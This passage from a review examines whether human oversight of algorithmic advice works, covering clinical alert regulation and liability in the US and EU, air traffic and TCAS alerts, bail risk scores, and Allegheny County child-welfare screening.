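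These experiments measure how people react to a short scenario, which is very different from a trial. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and must agree with each other. Many claims settle before they reach a jury. Like real jurors, the participants knew from the start that the patient had been harmed, which can make any missed warning look obvious.

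The experiments also didn't test whether jurors would accept alert fatigue as an excuse. The radiologist in these stories received one flag about one scan, and none of the stories described a doctor who had dismissed dozens of irrelevant warnings the same day.

### How US regulation relies on the doctor's review

Regulators have also treated a doctor's involvement as a safeguard. Ridgely and Greenberg trace the idea to a 1989 FDA draft policy that proposed not to regulate software if it involved "competent human intervention" before it could affect anyone's health. By 1996 the agency was less confident, because software was becoming so complex that it was hard to tell when practitioners understood it well enough to notice a significant error.

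Congress adopted a similar idea anyway in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under that law, decision software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation.

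In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on the third condition. The 2022 version had required software to offer a choice of recommendations. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change is sensible for cases with one right answer, but it leaves the doctor with no alternative to compare with the advice.

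The exemption leaves vendors without one defense against lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot bring certain state claims over a device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. Exempt software never goes through that process, so its makers have to rely on the learned intermediary argument and their contracts.

The FDA does not regulate the software because a doctor can review each recommendation, and the vendor can tell a court that the doctor was responsible for doing so. Both positions depend on the doctor's review, which provides no safeguard if the doctor is too busy to do it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that having a human in the loop is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack the time to question outputs or receive too many recommendations.

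*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale of authority. At A0, software only provides information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an order that a person must authorise, and at A3 it can act within limits without approval for each case. At A4 it manages care on its own and adapts as it goes. The card that offered to replace ketorolac with acetaminophen seems to belong at A2, since accepting it changes the order.

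Liu and Liu would require explicit, informed authorisation for each A2 action. A reflexive click would not qualify, so a system could be classified as A2 while its users treated it more like A3. Their scale is a proposal, and they accept that researchers still need to test whether different people would classify a system the same way.

According to the American Medical Association, a federal rule against discrimination in health care now also requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from the algorithms they use. They can hardly do that without information from the developer. Federal officials have approved a requirement that makers of electronic records give users certain information about the AI in their products.

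### Europe makes oversight a duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Under the US exemption, by contrast, the possibility of human review is a reason not to regulate the software.

Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

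In principle, these duties address some of the complaints about alerts. A hospital that gave a junior doctor 100 warnings a shift and no time to read them would struggle to show that it had provided support. But awareness of automation bias may not help much, since physicians in Pakistan scored lower when given flawed advice, even after 20 hours of training on AI.

The duties don't apply to AI in medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

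The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when the patient shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence.

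Two other provisions weaken the protections that US vendors rely on. A company cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and that liability stays the same even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software gave wrong advice and the doctor failed to notice, the patient could still claim the full amount from the software company.

Liability is harder to predict when a doctor ignores correct advice. A patient could argue that a system is defective if it hides important warnings among hundreds of useless ones, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Ridgely and Greenberg raised the same possibility under US law. No court has yet had the chance to decide the point under the new directive.

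### Who checks the advice after launch?

In November 2026 the AMA published a brief arguing that developers and health care organisations share responsibility with physicians for preventing harm from clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control how others develop and deploy it. The headline goes too far, because a position paper from a doctors' organisation doesn't change who is liable. The argument is still fair, because a doctor who sees one recommendation at a time can't tell that a system's accuracy has been falling for months.

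Someone has to look at the whole record to notice that, and there is little sign that clinicians have a formal role in doing so. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing the system after launch.

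Yesil does not name the review, and the article's claim that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is stronger than the evidence. A study about something else may not mention a monitoring committee that existed. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were typical and their reports complete, as many as a quarter of all deployments could have formal oversight and the sample might still include none of them.

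Guidance for developers has the same gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support based on patient data. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals, and none suggested involving them in monitoring a product after its release.

Hospital systems already log every override, which gives hospitals some of the data they would need for a monthly review. The review could identify alerts that nearly everyone dismisses and sudden changes in how clinicians respond. It would also create a legal risk, since a hospital that finds a faulty alert and leaves it running can no longer say it didn't know. Skipping the review is also risky, because a court can hold the hospital responsible for a flaw it should have known about.

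## Do the same patterns appear outside medicine?

Some of them do. Pilots and judges also disregard much of the advice they get from computers, and judges in two US states used risk scores less over time. But air traffic controllers still seem to respond to real warnings when many others are false, and child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught some scores that were wrong.

### Do false alarms make controllers ignore real ones?

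Air traffic controllers follow aircraft on radar, and software alerts them when two are about to come too close. Investigators have partly blamed some collisions on a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers who have seen too many false alerts stop responding to true ones.

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in records of 495 alerts. The researchers used aircraft tracks to determine which alerts were true and whether the controller had changed a plane's course. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they missed more true ones or took longer to respond. A companion paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts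 in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found no link between false alerts and planes getting too close.

As reasonable dismissal predicts, controllers ignored more alerts where more were false, and safety didn't measurably suffer. They could do this because they were already watching the same aircraft and often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them and responded less when it did. Their resistance to false alarms therefore seems to come from being able to see the problem for themselves.

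The result may not hold where a much larger share of alerts are false. About 55 percent of these alerts were true, while most drug alerts have a PPV of 20 to 40 percent. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts for planes flying between airports were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that a plane was too low. The estimates relied partly on how often controllers responded, so they may count as nuisances some alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace as false.

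### Instructions that pilots must follow

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When another plane gets dangerously close, TCAS gives the crew an instruction, such as to climb or descend. If both planes have the system, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The passenger jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction. The planes collided, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015). International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS over a controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

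The pilot still flies the TCAS manoeuvre but is not supposed to weigh it against other advice, so TCAS is not advisory in the usual sense. Unlike a hard stop in prescribing, though, it doesn't prevent the pilot from doing something else.

Pilots often don't follow instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to compare each plane's rate of climb or descent with the instruction, 8 and 12 seconds after the instruction began. The 12-second results cover only instructions that lasted at least that long.

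| Pilot's response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% |

The 8-second test is harsh, because the standard model of a pilot allows five seconds to react and the plane then needs time to change direction. A plane climbing at 1,500 feet a minute would need about 11 seconds to reach the required descent, even if the pilot reacted exactly as the model assumes. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that this strict method counts too many responses as opposite to the instruction, so they also tried a more lenient one that allows for reaction time. But by either method, pilots correctly followed no more than a third of the instructions to climb or descend.

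An earlier Eurocontrol study, described in Fortune, found that about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The two studies don't show that compliance has fallen, because the share of correct responses depends heavily on each study's method.

Alert fatigue is a poor explanation for these failures because the alerts were rare. The data contained 1,256 first instructions in more than nine million flight hours. That is about one every 7,200 hours, or one every nine years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. Michalski and Drozdowski didn't study the reasons for non-compliance, but their data count against the popular explanation that pilots ignore TCAS at low altitude because they can see the other plane. Pilots also failed to follow instructions at high altitude, where planes close in faster and are harder to spot.

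Lack of practice is a more plausible explanation. A Eurocontrol study summarised in *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered the less common instructions only about 30 percent of the time. But only about 5 percent of pilots involved in non-compliance reported having no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of training explains few of the failures. Pilots may know the rule and still be slow or clumsy applying it after years without an instruction.

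In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 flew for at least five minutes with TCAS apparently set to warn of nearby traffic but not tell the crew how to avoid it. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The screen still shows nearby aircraft in that mode, so a crew could easily mistake the lack of instructions for a sign that they are safe.

Airbus has responded by adding two functions to its planes. One reduces the number of instructions in crowded airspace. The other links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilot's display, so the plane can fly the manoeuvre itself if the autopilot is on. The hospital equivalents would be removing low-value alerts and letting the software change a clinician's order.

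### What pilots forget

Aviation also has better evidence than medicine on what happens to skills after years of automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. Most could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

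If the same is true in medicine, a doctor who relies on alerts might remember how to write a prescription but get worse at noticing when one is wrong. The analogy is loose because an autopilot takes over far more of the work than an alert does. The study also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had never used automation, a weakness it shares with the endoscopy studies.

### Judges who went back to their old habits

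Many US courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider these scores in bail decisions. The law steered judges towards releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but judges could do otherwise if they gave a reason.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study a law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly raised the share of defendants released. Both changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

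Risk scores for sentencing in Virginia also lost influence over time, according to a study by Stevenson and Doleac cited in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

A judge sees one score per defendant and doesn't have to dismiss it before continuing, so these declines probably have little to do with interruptions. Judges may never have believed the scores were better than their own judgment, and may have followed them only while the reform was new, though neither study shows what the judges were thinking.

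### Were judges right to override the scores?

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done after release. Researchers have to solve this problem to find out whether the same patterns appear outside medicine, while studies of drug alerts mostly avoid it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for instance, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated safest. Being stricter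 than the algorithm would therefore not, by itself, make a judge do worse on this test.

Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain someone. Their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by making their overrides at random.

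The more accurate judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it included. The two groups differed in how they used information the score left out. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

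These estimates depend on the statistical model. Without using the random assignment of cases, the researchers could say only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The study, published in a journal in 2025, also covered only 62 judges. Even so, it confirms the finding from hospitals that a low override rate doesn't mean the overrides are good.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared 948 cases in which the judge saw a risk score and recommendation with 943 in which the judge did not. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it, but they were no more accurate. The recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

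The two studies differed in their questions as well as their tools. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it, so a harsher tool would tend to make more of these mistakes. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing judges with their algorithm. The Dane County tool might therefore rank defendants quite well but recommend cash bail too often, which the county could fix by raising the threshold for recommending it. This is an inference that neither study tested.

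Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. In the experiments, by contrast, doctors adopted wrong answers. But those experiments planted errors or used questions with known answers, while a court can't easily tell which of its scores were wrong.

### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and help decide whether the county should investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's risk. The county was to investigate families with the highest scores unless a supervisor agreed to an exception.

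A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some of the score's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners did change their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

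This is some of the best evidence that people can catch a system's errors in real work. It is more informative than an override rate because the researchers knew, independently of the screeners' judgment, which scores were wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow those scores, but they may still have followed many of them.

This was probably possible because the screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in county records. If the software miscounted earlier reports about a family, a screener who had read those records could see that the score didn't fit. Clinicians in the children's emergency department, who removed most of the invented statements from AI-written summaries, may have had a similar advantage because they had just treated the patients. Screeners also had a recognised way to disagree, which was to take the case to a supervisor.

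The same information would help less with an error in the records themselves. If a family has many past reports only because a hostile neighbour kept calling, both the software and the screener may overestimate the risk. A technical fault is relatively easy to catch because the correct facts exist elsewhere.

Screeners may also have reduced unequal treatment. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that following the Allegheny algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that screeners' decisions narrowed it to 9 percent. The screeners were clearly doing more than approving the scores, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that their individual decisions were right.

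### Does human oversight make bad tools look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. The policies still reassure the public that somebody is in control, so agencies can adopt flawed tools without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who made the final decision.

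Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

Much of the clinical evidence supports Green, because doctors overrode good and bad alerts alike. The US exemption for advisory software also does not require proof that doctors review the advice.

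There is less direct evidence that oversight makes flawed tools more acceptable to the public. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes nearly the reverse, with the tool making the judges' decisions look more legitimate. Under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Both effects could occur in the same court if the agency cited the judge's oversight to defend the tool while the judge cited the score to defend a decision.

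The best reply to Green is that oversight should be compared with the realistic alternatives. If Allegheny County had let its software decide automatically, the faulty scores would have determined what happened to some families. Abandoning the software would have prevented that error, but screeners working alone make mistakes too. Imperfect oversight can therefore be worth having, and one failure in one field doesn't show that it will fail everywhere.

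This reply refutes the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but Green's main demand still holds. Allegheny's screeners caught errors, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions worse, and nobody could have predicted either result from a policy that only required a human decision. An agency that wants to rely on oversight needs to test it with its own staff and tool.

### What could explain the differences?

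Five features of the work may help explain why people respond so differently. The table combines figures from the studies with judgments about each job. The entries on timing, information and cost are mostly judgments.

| Setting | Warnings or scores per person | How common real problems are | When the outcome is known | Independent information | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
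| Hospital drug alerts | Often many a day | Mostly 20–40% of alerts | Days later, or never | Patient and record, but checking takes time | The patient if a danger is missed; the doctor's time if the alert is false |
| Conflict alerts | Varies widely | 55% of alerts in the main study | Within minutes | Radar, already in view | People on board; the controller may be blamed |
| TCAS instructions | About one per 7,000 flight hours | No comparable figure | Usually within a minute | Traffic display, controller and sometimes the window | People on board, including the pilot |
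| Bail scores | One per defendant | About 16% of released defendants in the mid-Atlantic city | Months later; never for those jailed | Charges and background report | The defendant if jailed needlessly; the public and the judge's reputation after a bad release |
| Child-welfare scores | One per report | Serious harm is uncommon | Months or years later | The call and county records | The child if harm is missed; the family if the investigation is needless |

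With so few settings, and with compliance measured differently in each, the comparison can suggest explanations but can't test them.

The number of warnings can't fully explain why people ignore advice. Pilots get very few TCAS instructions and often respond incorrectly, and judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Cutting alerts may still help doctors, since the clinical studies found that attention fell somewhat as alerts accumulated. But if a hospital cut its alerts to a handful of rare emergencies, its doctors, like pilots, could get little practice in responding. The hospital would then need to rehearse those emergencies, as airlines do in simulators.

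Having information independent of the software seems to matter most for catching errors. Controllers could see the planes and screeners could check the records, and both groups departed from the software in sensible ways. But access to the information isn't enough, because people in the prescribing experiment had it and still left the checking to the software. The important difference may be that controllers and screeners had to look at the information anyway to do their jobs.

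Extra information can also make decisions worse, as it did for judges deciding whether to jail defendants. Most gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. Feedback might have corrected this, but a judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved and may not hear for months how a released one did behave. Doctors have a similar problem, because a patient harmed by an overridden alert may fall ill at home or see another doctor. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, find out within minutes whether two planes have passed safely.

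Fast feedback can mislead when disasters are rare. In the earlier Eurocontrol study, a quarter of the pilots responded incorrectly, but none of the incidents led to an accident. A pilot who turns the wrong way and lands safely has little reason to think the response was dangerous. Most doctors who mistakenly override an alert also see no harm, so they may learn that overriding is safe.

The consequences of each kind of error may affect which advice people follow. In a second study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice risks a scandal, while needless detention harms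 the defendant. Doctors have almost the opposite incentive with drug alerts, because following a false alert immediately takes up their time, while ignoring a true one usually has no consequences for them.

Personal risk doesn't guarantee compliance either. Pilots would die in the collision that TCAS is meant to prevent, yet many of them still respond too weakly or too late. For them, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of practice and time than a lack of motivation.
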